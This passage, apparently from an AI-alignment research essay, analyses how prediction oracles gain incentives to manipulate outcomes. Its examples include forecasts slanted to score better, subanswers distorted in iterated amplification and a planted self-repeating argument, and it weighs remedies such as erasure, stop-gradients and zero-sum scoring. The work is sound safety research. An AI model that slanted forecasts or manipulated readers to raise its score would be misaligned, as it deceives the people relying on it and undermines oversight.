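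A developer who retrains still has to observe the outcomes. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that such partial records can misdirect retraining and undermine the guarantee that it reaches a stable model. Erasure avoids one version of this problem, because chance, not the oracle's answer, decides which runs people score. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population defies them. A dataset refreshed only from existing clients could then make an oracle look more accurate than it is.

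### Christiano's question about fixed points

Christiano described ordinary training in similar terms in the 2019 exchange. People gather data while some system is in use, then search for the parameters that would have predicted those data best, not for parameters that would do well once deployed. Christiano accepted that this process converges to a fixed point, then asked, "But why do we care / why is that bad?" He saw the aim as getting useful work from machine learning "without introducing powerful optimization working at cross-purposes to humans".

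This is a persuasive reply to the worry about steering. Treutlein and Hudson, who appear as Johannes and Rubi in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, reach a similar view in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. They argue that a system trained on historical data gains nothing by learning to influence outcomes, because it can't change those data. They prefer an oracle that settles on stable predictions to one that seeks optimal ones, because the first reports what it believes and doesn't select the world in which its forecast will come true. But the training method matters. They point out that a method that tries out predictions and reinforces those that score well would move toward optimal predictions instead.

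Stability does not guarantee a good result, though. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learner can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they help to cause, but that these can be the least accurate forecasts available. Suppose backers fund a project if the forecast of its success is above 50%, drop it if the forecast is below 50%, and toss a coin at exactly 50%. Funded projects succeed and dropped ones fail. With a forecast of 50%, the project succeeds half the time, so retraining returns 50% again. The expected squared error of this forecast is 0.25, and every other forecast has a lower one. A forecast of 100% is just as stable and has an error of zero.

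Accurate predictions can also hide harm. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss an employment service that predicts who will stay out of work for a long time and withholds its best training courses from those at high risk. Without training, these people remain unemployed, so the predictions stay accurate "for the wrong reason". An official who sees the predictions confirmed may conclude that the outcomes were unavoidable. In earlier work with Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although these workers stood to benefit most.

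So a fixed point can be bad for the people involved even if the system never steered towards it. Christiano was asking about a different danger, a capable system that searches for ways to influence people, and neither example contradicts him on that. But the examples show that an operator has to check which fixed point training has reached. The same issue arises within a single question when an oracle can choose among several self-confirming predictions.

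### Paths from an answer to a score

Causal diagrams express Dai's argument without numbers. A causal influence diagram has a node for an agent's decision, one or more nodes for its score, and nodes for the variables between them, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an agent as having an instrumental control incentive over a variable if changing only the decision's influence on that variable would change the agent's score. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score.

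For an oracle that answers two questions in sequence, the paths from the first answer to a later score are these:

| Objective and conditions | Path from the first answer to a later score |
|---|---|
| Real-world objective | answer 1 → question 2 → score 2 |
| Fixed weights, complete and true history | none |
| Fixed weights, no history | answer 1 → state of the world → outcome 2 → score 2 |
| Fixed weights, false history | answer 1 → facts missing from the record → outcome 2 → score 2 |
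| Refreshed weights, later rounds count | answer 1 → next dataset → later score |

In the row without a path, the first answer still influences what the client asks next. But the oracle is scored on an input drawn from *D*, so no arrow leads from the client's actual next question to the score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows that erasure instead cuts the path from an answer to its own score.

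Everitt and colleagues apply the method to a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows can change a user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so it may have an incentive to influence those opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. They warn that this works only if the model accurately describes the original user. A model trained on clicks that earlier posts had already influenced would include the effect it was meant to exclude, as a refreshed dataset does.

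*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the remedy. Designers choose a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means, such as a person's political beliefs, and calculate the agent's score as if that part had developed without the agent's influence. In the paper's toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. When the designers score the agent as if the person were still on the path, the short route is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one for a reward of 1. It still takes the short route if the person falls in by accident.

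The substituted value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. *D* has to meet the same condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest freezing the value at its starting point, predicting how it would naturally change, or working out what would have happened under a trusted default policy. Each has a counterpart for an oracle. For example, an operator who wanted up-to-date weights could take them from questions asked by people the oracle's answers have not reached.

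A system with no incentive to change users' preferences can still change them. In a simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues found that their method for removing the incentive slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

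Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and that their accuracy depends on how well the designer knows what causes what. A designer who trusted the records would draw Dai's oracle with no path from the first answer to a later score, but that path would exist if the oracle could falsify the records.

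## What an oracle that cares only about the current question may still manipulate

An oracle with the current-question objective takes every other run as given, so it has no reason to influence what people ask next. But its answer may change the outcome it is predicting. If investors trust the oracle, it can make share prices rise or fall by forecasting that they will. Either forecast would affect its score on the current question, so even a myopic oracle, which cares only about that score, has a reason to compare them and choose the one that leads to a more predictable market.

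### Choosing between self-confirming predictions

Rubi and Johannes describe a question with two possible results, A and B. If the oracle announces an 80% chance of A, then A has an 80% chance of happening. If it announces 30%, A has a 30% chance. Both predictions are self-confirming, so the oracle would be honest in making either one. When the score is 1 minus the squared error, the first has an expected score of 0.84 and the second 0.79. Under the log score the figures are −0.50 and −0.61, so an oracle that maximises either score announces 80%.

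An oracle could instead truthfully report its probability estimates. It would have no preference between the two predictions and would need some other way to break the tie. Wherever forecasts can't affect outcomes, this policy produces the same answers as maximising a proper score. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce the truthful policy, because it is simpler. Both policies require the oracle to estimate probabilities, but only the maximiser also has to work out which report would score highest.

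The maximiser's preference comes from a property of all strictly proper scores, which are scores whose expected value is highest only for the honest report. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of a forecast *p* when the event's true probability is also *p*. For a strictly proper score, *G* curves upwards like a bowl. So if several predictions are self-confirming, the one with the highest expected score is always the one that gives the event the highest or the lowest probability. If the score treats A and B alike, it is the one furthest from 50%.

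A designer could reverse this preference by accident. Suppose the oracle loses one point whenever A happens. The deduction doesn't depend on the forecast, so the score is still strictly proper, but it now rewards the oracle for making A less likely. The expected scores become 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04 for the first prediction and 0.79 − 0.30 = 0.49 for the second, so the oracle announces 30%.

Rubi and Johannes warn that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile AI. A single forecast will rarely have enough influence to bring about such a world. They also conjecture that self-confirming predictions will tend to look good to the people who read them. If an oracle predicts that readers will do something and regret it, they won't do it, and the prediction fails. But readers may still make a bad prediction come true if they don't realise that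 their action causes the outcome. Investors who read that prices will fall may also make it come true, because each has good reason to sell even though the selling hurts them all.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

That reassurance applies only to self-confirming predictions, and a score-maximiser will often choose something else. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the probability of a run becomes

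*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The three honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, because these are the values at which *f*(*p*) = *p*. None of them has the lowest expected squared error:

| Forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that minimises squared error therefore announces that a run is certain. This overstates the danger and makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

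The slope of the expected score shows why this happens. As *p* changes, the expected score changes at the rate

*G*″(*p*)[*f*(*p*) − *p*] + *f*′(*p*)*G*′(*p*).

The first term rewards moving the forecast towards the true probability, and the second rewards moving the true probability to a value where a forecaster can score well. At an honest forecast, the first term is zero but the second usually isn't, so the oracle can raise its score by moving away from honesty. The second term is zero only if the forecast has no influence on the true probability at that point or *G* is flat there.

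An oracle can have reason to manipulate even when there is only one honest answer. Suppose a forecast of *p* makes the event's probability *f*(*p*) = 0.525 + 0.25*p*, so raising the forecast by four percentage points raises the probability by one. The only honest forecast is 70%, with an expected squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 80% makes the true probability 72.5% and lowers the expected squared error to 0.205, the minimum.

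Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper score avoids the problem. For any such score and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which that forecast is the only honest one and its influence is weak in this sense, yet a dishonest forecast scores higher. They also showed that if *f* is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that the best forecast is both honest and strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

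The size of the error depends on how much influence the oracle has. Let *L* be the most that the true probability can move for each point of change in the forecast. On a two-outcome question under squared error, the paper's bound implies that the best forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most *L*/2, or 12.5 percentage points when *L* = 0.25. Under the log score, the maximum is about 0.22*L*, or 5.6 points for the same *L*. In the paper's simulations, these limits were tight for values of *L* up to 0.5.

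They also simulated questions with five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated ways in which a forecast could affect the outcome. The Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. It was above 0.076 in half of the cases and above 0.138 in a quarter, so errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. But these forecasts had a lot of influence. On average, a change in the forecast could shift the probabilities by over half the size of the change. An oracle whose readers mostly ignored it would make smaller errors.

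### Changing the score

For two-outcome questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scores that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided *L* has a known limit. They use a score for which *G*′(*p*) = *e*<sup>*Kp*</sup>, which keeps the error to at most *L*/*K*. Keeping it within one percentage point when *L* is 0.5 requires *K* = 50. A small misreport then lowers the oracle's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. A model trained on this score might learn to predict well when the probability is near two-thirds and badly when it is near one-half. They proved that under any score with such a guarantee, the penalty for a misreport varies exponentially with the probability in this way. Even with such a score, the oracle prefers either the highest or the lowest of several self-confirming predictions.

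With three outcomes, no proper score, even one with extreme stakes, can make the error arbitrarily small for every *f* with a given *L*. When *L* is small, the error that remains possible grows at least in proportion to *L*.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes avoiding this by no longer scoring each outcome separately. If *q* is the true probability after the forecast, the expected squared error again splits into the forecast's inaccuracy, (*p* − *q*)², and the event's unpredictability, *q*(1 − *q*). An oracle scored only on the first part gains nothing by making the event more predictable. The 80% and 30% predictions both have an error of zero, so the oracle no longer prefers one to the other. In the example with one honest forecast, 70% also has an error of zero, while 80% has an error of 0.0056.

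The difficulty is that nobody observes *q*. Operators can estimate the first part if they see *n* independent outcomes under the same forecast. If the event happens in a share *m* of them, the estimate is

(*m* − *p*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1),

which is correct on average for any *n* of two or more. This could work for a forecast that covers many similar patients. It can't work for an election, which happens only once.

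### Training that gives no credit for influence

Developers can also leave the score alone and change how training uses it. Most machine-learning systems learn by gradient steps, small adjustments in whatever direction improves the score. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating that direction. If it is applied to *f*(*p*), the second term in the slope disappears, leaving

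*G*″(*p*)[*f*(*p*) − *p*].

When *G*″ is positive, this is zero only at an honest forecast. Treutlein and Hudson describe a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the forecast that best fits the oracle's beliefs about the world, and the other updates those beliefs to account for the forecast. Neither part can do better by changing alone if and only if the prediction is self-confirming, which is the condition for performative stability.

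Ordinary online training can have the same effect without a special instruction. The system makes a forecast, the developer observes what happens, and the gradient step makes the system more likely to predict that outcome next time. The gradient calculation treats the outcome as data and ignores the forecast's part in causing it. But Treutlein and Hudson note that the incentive can return if developers try several learning algorithms and keep the one with the best total score over a long period, because they may select an algorithm that exploits its influence on outcomes.

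Even with stop-gradients, the starting forecast in the bank example determines whether the bank will probably fail. Training in small steps moves any starting forecast above 60% to 90% and any below 60% to 10%, and either final forecast would be accurate.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, tries to remove the oracle's choice between self-confirming predictions. In one example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure true. Any rule the oracle uses to pick one gives it discretion that it could learn to exploit. Heitzig would have it report a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of it as their answer, and the oracle must report the smallest such set.

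Such a set always exists, and it contains a single number if the forecast has no influence. If the oracle reports intervals, then under a mild assumption about how people react, one end of the interval is the probability when the oracle gives no answer, and the other is the self-confirming prediction that repeated questioning would reach. Suppose the start-up's chance is 30% with no answer and repeated questioning drives it down to 10%. The founder is told 10% to 30%, and never learns that 90% would also have been self-confirming. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-confirming prediction, but here its interval would stretch from 10% to 90% and tell her very little.

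Heitzig's rule removes the choice only if the oracle honestly estimates how people would react to each possible set, and it is hard to design proper scores for answers that are sets. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead keeps single predictions and lets a separate part of the system choose a safer one when several are self-confirming.

### Where erasure falls short

Erasure removes the outcome channel more directly, because the oracle earns a score only when nobody has read its answer. In the 80/20 case, it would predict what happens if nobody reads its answer, and neither self-confirming prediction would score better for being self-confirming.

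This works only if people can't learn the hidden answer some other way. The earlier worry was that they would repeat an erased question in different words. Rubi and Johannes treat this as one case of a wider problem, that answers to different questions can be logically connected. If an erasure hides the oracle's forecast of a company's profits but people have read its forecasts of the company's sales and costs, they already know most of the hidden answer. The oracle is then scored on a world it has influenced, so training again pushes it towards self-confirming predictions.

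Other oracles can have the same effect even if nobody repeats a question. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer will stay hidden but knows that people will read the other's. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment, a company's profit was 4.2 plus 0.6 times any published forecast. If two such oracles forecast that profit, each one's best answer is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's. The answers are consistent with each other only if both are 10.5, which is the self-confirming prediction that erasure was supposed to avoid.

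Rubi and Johannes consider asking what would happen if no oracle could exist, but nobody knows how to train for that, since no real run takes place in such a world. They also suggest imagining that a simpler system with fixed forecasts has replaced the oracle. The oracle would then predict how people would react to the simpler system's forecast, and its own answer would not affect the outcome it predicts.

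Training is also slow, because the oracle learns only from erased runs. If one run in a hundred is erased, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions, and people lose the answers to 1,000 of them. For a share price three months ahead, each example also takes three months to arrive. Erasing more runs would speed up training but deprive people of more answers.

Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if no one read its answer. Someone who asks for advice intends to read it, so such a forecast describes the wrong world. This doesn't matter for next week's rainfall, which is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast, but the founder's chances could differ by 60 percentage points. Knowing her chances without a forecast might still help her decide whether to publish one.

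### Forecasts for each possible decision

When a forecast affects the outcome only through someone's decision, the oracle can give a separate forecast for each decision they might make. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a case in which no single forecast can be right. An event has an 80% chance if officials do nothing and a 25% chance if they intervene, and they intervene whenever the forecast is above 50%. A forecast above 50% therefore makes the true chance 25%, and any other forecast makes it 80%. A forecast of 80% without intervention and 25% with it is correct whatever they decide.

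An oracle that gives a separate forecast for each possible action can be scored only on the forecast for the action taken. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients if a model puts their risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Under squared error, the single forecast that scores best is exactly 70%, so the hospital withholds extra care and 90% of these patients die. Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't solve the problem. If the model honestly reports 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital gives the care and the expected squared error is 0.16. If it instead reports 90% and 95%, the hospital withholds the care, so the false 95% forecast is never tested and the expected error is only 0.09.

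Boeken reports a general impossibility theorem. An ordinary proper score can't guarantee correct forecasts in every situation where some outcomes are easier to predict than others, even when the oracle forecasts each decision separately. One remedy is to score the oracle by how well things turn out for the person deciding. Someone must then write down what that person values, and part of the appeal of an oracle was avoiding that task.

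Hudson instead proposes using at least two predictors and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The hospital judges each option by the most favourable forecast from any predictor. Suppose one predictor falsely reports 95% with extra care while the other honestly reports 20%. The hospital relies on the 20% and gives the care. The false forecast has an expected squared error of 0.7225 and the honest one 0.16, so the first predictor scores −0.5625. If both had reported 95%, the hospital would have withheld care and both would have scored zero, but either could have gained 0.5625 by reporting 20% instead. Making patients' outcomes easier to predict helps both predictors equally, so it cancels out of the difference.

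Hudson proved that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by being the only one to change its report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they would have chosen with full knowledge, and the forecasts for that action are honest, though forecasts for the other actions may be wrong. Hudson also proved that, among scores that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind can produce this result. Developers are therefore unlikely to choose such a score by chance.

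Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training gave the models full credit for influencing a simulated decision-maker. Models trained in the ordinary way became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving. In a second test, Hudson took a model that had already learned to manipulate and trained it against a slightly different version of itself. This removed the behaviour faster and more completely than removing the reward for influence.

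So far this has worked only in a toy environment, and the theorem assumes that the predictors have the same information. If one predictor has no information and always predicts 50%, its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting its score only takes away a constant and leaves the other predictor's incentive to manipulate intact. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each restaurant but not each dish, so the predictor can still influence what the diner orders. A share-price forecast is harder still, because it affects the price through the separate decisions of thousands of investors, and no one can list all the combinations.

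### Predictions that have not yet resolved

"Accuracy on the current question" can also mean either the accuracy an oracle expects when it gives its answer or its accuracy once the outcome is known. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle maximising the second has a reason to make its old predictions come true if it gets a chance to influence the outcomes.

Suppose that on Monday an oracle gives an 80% chance that a merger will be complete by Friday. On Wednesday, a shareholder asks it how serious the regulator's objections are. If an honest answer leaves the merger's chances at 80%, Monday's forecast has an expected squared error of 0.16. If playing down the objections raises the chances to 95%, the expected error falls to 0.07. An oracle that judges itself in hindsight would play them down if doing so lost it less than 0.09 on Wednesday's question. Under the current-question objective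 as defined here, the oracle ignores Monday's forecast when it answers on Wednesday, so it doesn't have this reason to slant its answer.

The two kinds of oracle behave identically on historical data, where neither can affect an outcome after predicting it. Rubi and Johannes consider hindsight the more dangerous but don't know how to select against it in training. The rules of Armstrong's 2019 contest would remove the opportunity to affect an outcome through later answers, since they allowed no further question until the oracle had received its score. But an oracle asked to predict a share price three months ahead could then answer no other questions for three months.

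Rubi and Johannes also discuss an oracle that cares about everything within a short period instead of one question. If it counts unresolved predictions, it can immediately make them more likely to prove accurate, however short the period is. If it counts only predictions that resolve within the period, it may have too little time to influence them, but it has no reason to be accurate about anything that resolves later.

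## Nested use: when people consult the oracle to produce the answer it must predict

Some questions take too long to resolve for an oracle to learn from the outcomes. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Developers who trained a system on how transit schemes turned out would wait ten years for each new batch of data. They could instead train it to copy human judgements, but those may be far from the best possible.

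Their alternative is iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones about costs, risks and likely passengers, puts these to several copies of the AI system in training and combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer in one step. At first its answers are random, so it learns only what a person can answer unaided. Once it has learned to answer those questions, it can help the person with slightly harder ones, and it learns those too. If all goes well, it ends up approximating an "exponentially large team" of copies of the person.

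Christiano and his co-authors tried this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct solutions. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved puzzles. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether people can break down real problems in the same way.

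### Hubinger's design

Hubinger's entry in Armstrong's contest was a way to do iterated amplification with a counterfactual oracle. Let *M* be the oracle, *H* the human and *Q* the question.

1. The oracle commits to an answer, *M*(*Q*), and as usual earns a reward only if an erasure hides it.
2. After an erasure, *H* answers *Q*. While doing so, *H* may ask the oracle any question except *Q* itself. The result is *H*(*Q*|*M*).
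3. Each subquestion has its own chance of an erasure. Without one, *H* reads the oracle's subanswer. With one, a person works out the subanswer in the same way, with the oracle's help on further subquestions, and *H* presumably uses that.
4. An automated system, such as a language model, compares the two answers to *Q*. The oracle's loss is *d*(*H*(*Q*|*M*), *M*(*Q*)), where *d* measures the distance between two answers and is zero if they match.

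On an ordinary day, the council immediately gets the oracle's prediction of what a person would have concluded after consulting it at length. People carry out that long consultation only after an erasure.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the ideal end point of such training as a massive tree of people consulting one another. The hope is that people, whom the designers can choose and instruct, then do all the reasoning that shapes the final answer.

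### Why a fixed distribution no longer favours honesty

In sequential use, the fixed-distribution objective favoured honesty because the expected score on an input depended on the oracle's answer to that input and to no other. Nested use breaks this condition. Let *q* be the subquestion "How much will the first design cost?" *H*'s conclusion about *Q* depends on what the oracle says about *q*, so the objective becomes

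*J*<sub>fixed</sub>(*p*) = *D*(*q*) · *V*(*q*, *p*(*q*)) + *D*(*Q*) · *V*(*Q*, *p*(*Q*), *p*(*q*)).

The subanswer *p*(*q*) now appears in both terms, so a loss in the first can pay for a gain in the second.

Suppose the two designs are closely matched, and convert the distance into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the answers agree. An honest cost estimate has an expected score of 0.80. It leaves *H* undecided, so the oracle finds *H*'s conclusion hard to predict and expects only 0.60 on the main question. An estimate that greatly overstates the cost scores 0.70. But *H* will then almost certainly reject the first design, which raises the expected score on the main question to 0.95. With equal weights, the averages are

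honest: (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70

slanted: (0.70 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.825

and the oracle slants its estimate. The council suffers even on days when nobody consults the oracle about costs. It reads *M*(*Q*), which predicts what *H* would have concluded from a false estimate.

Adding the history to the input solved the matching problem in sequential use, but it can't help here. The oracle commits to *M*(*Q*) before *H* asks about the cost, so there is no subanswer to record yet. Operators could instead have *H* collect the subanswers first and attach them to *Q*. An honest estimate and a slanted one would then produce different inputs, each with its own fixed weight, and the honest estimate would again score better. But people would have to collect subanswers every time they asked a question, and the oracle would only learn to combine them. Christiano and colleagues train a model of this kind,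 which predicts the person's subquestions and final answer, but they use it only to generate training examples for the main system.

The result doesn't require equal weights. Slanting improves the oracle's score whenever the main question has more than two-ninths of the combined weight. If *D* contains only the questions people ultimately care about, subquestions have zero weight and slanting their answers carries no penalty. In sequential use, zero weight led to a tie, but here it makes the slanted estimate strictly better. Christiano and colleagues say that the training questions must include all the subquestions people will ask, so that the system becomes a useful assistant. The incentive to slant is a second reason to include them, though including them is not enough by itself to remove that incentive.

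The three objectives compare the two estimates as follows:

| Objective | What it compares | Honest | Slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-distribution | average over both questions | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| Current-question | score on the subquestion | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Real-world | total over both questions, if both count | 1.40 | 1.65 |

Under the current-question objective, the oracle treats the run on *Q* as fixed when it answers *q*, so it gives the honest estimate. When it answers *Q*, it predicts *H*'s conclusion as well as it can, with an expected score of 0.60. Christiano saw no problem with the design for this reason, and he suggested thinking of the subquestions as going to other oracles. Christiano and colleagues similarly list an advantage that copies have over teams of people, which is that each copy is trained only to solve the problem it is given, so nobody has to manage incentives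 or office politics.

*Open Problems with Myopia* applies the same reasoning to a system that imitates people and cares only about the present step. Such a system would never give someone a simple plan just because it would be easier to imitate that person carrying it out. The example leaves aside the possibility that separate runs influence one another by predicting each other's reasoning, which Dai called "simulation warfare".

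The real-world objective favours the slanted estimate. Nested use also gives the oracle a new way to influence which questions it receives, because its answers can affect which subquestions *H* asks. If a vague cost estimate led *H* to ask three follow-up questions worth 0.80 each, they could add 2.40 to the total. An oracle that minimised total error would instead favour answers that left *H* with nothing more to ask.

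A subanswer can be slanted even if every figure in it is correct. Hubinger notes that a system trying to make the person consulting it more predictable might simplify its output, which would make the output less useful. A cost estimate that leaves out a disputed risk is simplified in this way, and a reader would have trouble telling it from one that is just concise.

### An answer that asks its reader to repeat it

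A commenter on Armstrong's post described the extreme case, in which the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument that the reader should give this same argument as their own answer. If *H* asks the oracle about costs and is persuaded by this text, *T*, then *H* returns *T* as the answer to *Q*. The oracle's hidden answer to *Q* is also *T*, so the distance between the two answers is zero, even if *T* never mentions transit. In the commenter's words, the oracle "scores perfectly on every inner node" of the tree.

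A text that could persuade anyone in this way may not exist, but weaker versions are easy to imagine. If the oracle answers every subquestion with "experts disagree", *H* may well conclude that experts disagree. Christiano and colleagues had to allow for something similar in their experiments, where the program standing in for the person returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. They excluded these answers when measuring accuracy because a system can easily predict them without learning the task.

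The commenter's description covers only "inner" questions. Someone who answers a simple question without consulting the oracle never reads *T*, so *T* scores badly there. Suppose that honest answers score 0.80 on these bottom questions and 0.60 on all the others, and that one copy of *T* among the subanswers is enough to persuade a reader. The oracle has to plant *T* in one bottom answer, where its score falls from 0.80 to 0. Each question above it on the way to the top then scores 1.00 instead of 0.60. If every question has equal weight, the fixed-distribution objective breaks even when there are two levels above the planted answer and favours *T* when there are three. Deeper trees, which are the reason for using amplification, make *T* more attractive.

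The current-question objective doesn't reward the planted answer, *T*. If the oracle already answered every question with *T*, then *T* would be the best prediction wherever people consult it. But on the most basic questions, which people answer unaided, honest answers would score better. Once the oracle gave those, people one level up would stop returning *T*, so honest answers would score better there too, and so on up the levels. This requires every chain of subquestions to end with one that people answer unaided. If people could always consult the oracle once more, *T* could remain the best prediction at every level, even under the current-question objective. The chains in Christiano and colleagues' puzzles did end, because the program got correct answers to the most basic questions directly instead of from the model.

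### Erasing every subanswer

In response to Dai's worry, Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only if erasures also hide all of its subanswers. People then answer every subquestion themselves, so no oracle answer can influence *H*(*Q*|*M*), and *p*(*q*) drops out of the second term of the formula. An oracle that overstates the cost loses 0.10 and gains nothing.

This rule makes rewards extremely rare. If each run has an independent 1% chance of an erasure, a main question and its three subquestions are all erased only once in 100 million times. Hubinger accepted that nobody could train an oracle on so few rewards, and offered the rule only for cases where designers can specify what the oracle maximises without much training data. Operators could instead make a single random draw for the main question and all its subquestions, which would bring the chance back to 1%.

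They would still have to do the work. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, answering one question took between three and ten calls to the model. If people ask that many subquestions each time, the number of questions they must answer by hand is:

| Levels of subquestions | Three per question | Ten per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 40 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 364 | 111,111 |
| 10 | 88,573 | 11,111,111,111 |

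At an hour per question and 2,000 working hours a year, the ten-level tree with three subquestions per question would take one person about 44 years. With ten subquestions per question, it would take more than five million years.

Making erasures rare doesn't help, because a counterfactual oracle predicts what would really happen after an erasure. Dai pointed out that people in that situation would run out of resources before they finished, so an accurate prediction would describe an abandoned project and would not be useful. Iterated amplification normally avoids this because each person works through only one level and uses the model's answers for everything below it, but complete erasure removes those answers.

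Dai suggested asking instead what some people would write down if they thought about the question for a while without consulting the oracle. Dai's own contest entry, described on Armstrong's page, asks the oracle to predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum over some future period if nobody sees its answer. The oracle is scored on how similar its predicted posts are to the ones readers actually rate highest. For suggestions of this kind, *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* awarded Dai the $350 prize for the best question to a counterfactual oracle. Such questions require no subquestions, so there are no subanswers to slant. But the oracle can then predict only what people could have produced in the time available, and amplification was meant to go beyond that.

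### More erasures or larger rewards for subquestions

Hubinger also proposed two compromises for an oracle that has to learn from actual rewards. Operators could make erasures more likely with each subquestion, or make rewards grow exponentially with depth in the tree. Both were meant to make most of the expected reward come from cases of complete erasure.

To test the first, let *s* be the chance that an erasure hides the cost estimate, given that one has already hidden *M*(*Q*). The slant gains 0.35 on the main question if *H* reads the estimate and loses 0.10 on the subquestion if an erasure hides it. Its expected effect on the total reward is

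0.35(1 − *s*) − 0.10*s* = 0.35 − 0.45*s*,

which is negative only when *s* is above about 78%. But if each person asks three subquestions, the expected number of questions that people answer by hand is multiplied by 3*s* at each level. It shrinks with depth only if *s* is below a third. At 78% it more than doubles at each level, and a ten-level tree requires about 8,400 answers. In this example, no erasure rate both removes the reason to overstate the cost and keeps the work from growing with every level.

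The second compromise avoids most of that work, because with *s* at 1% people rarely have to answer a subquestion themselves. But the oracle's loss on the subquestion also rarely counts, so its reward there must be about 350 times as large as on the main question, or it would gain from the slant. If the same factor applied at each of five levels, rewards at the bottom would be about five trillion times as large as at the top, and almost everything the oracle learned would come from a few very rare runs.

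Even then, smaller slants would increase the oracle's total reward. Under a score such as squared error, moving an estimate away from the honest value reduces the reward for that estimate in proportion to the square of the distance, while the gain on the main question can be proportional to the distance itself. For a small enough slant, the gain is therefore larger than the loss. Making the reward factor ten times as large makes the best slant a tenth of the size but doesn't eliminate it.

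Dai asked whether these ideas were still useful if complete erasure was not sensible to approximate. The doubt seems right for the first compromise, which removes the incentive only by moving closer to the tree that nobody can complete. The second gives up on complete erasure in practice and amounts to weighting subquestions heavily, which reduces slanting but requires much more training.

Hubinger called Dai's objection a good point and turned to other ideas, including a loss whose values sum to zero across the tree. He also noted that people could go back to the original design if the oracle optimized only its reward for a single call, and not for the calls made underneath it. Such an oracle would have the current-question objective.

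Later work looked for a decision rule that would give a system this narrow concern. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* makes an agent myopic by modifying causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by its effects. It argues that such agents could be competitive if they simulated something like the tree of people consulting one another. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* treats LCDT as proof that a system which "just imitates" the tree is possible. But it says the eventual solution is unlikely to look much like LCDT, because having to specify what counts as an agent adds a lot of complexity.

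### When a target depends on the predictor

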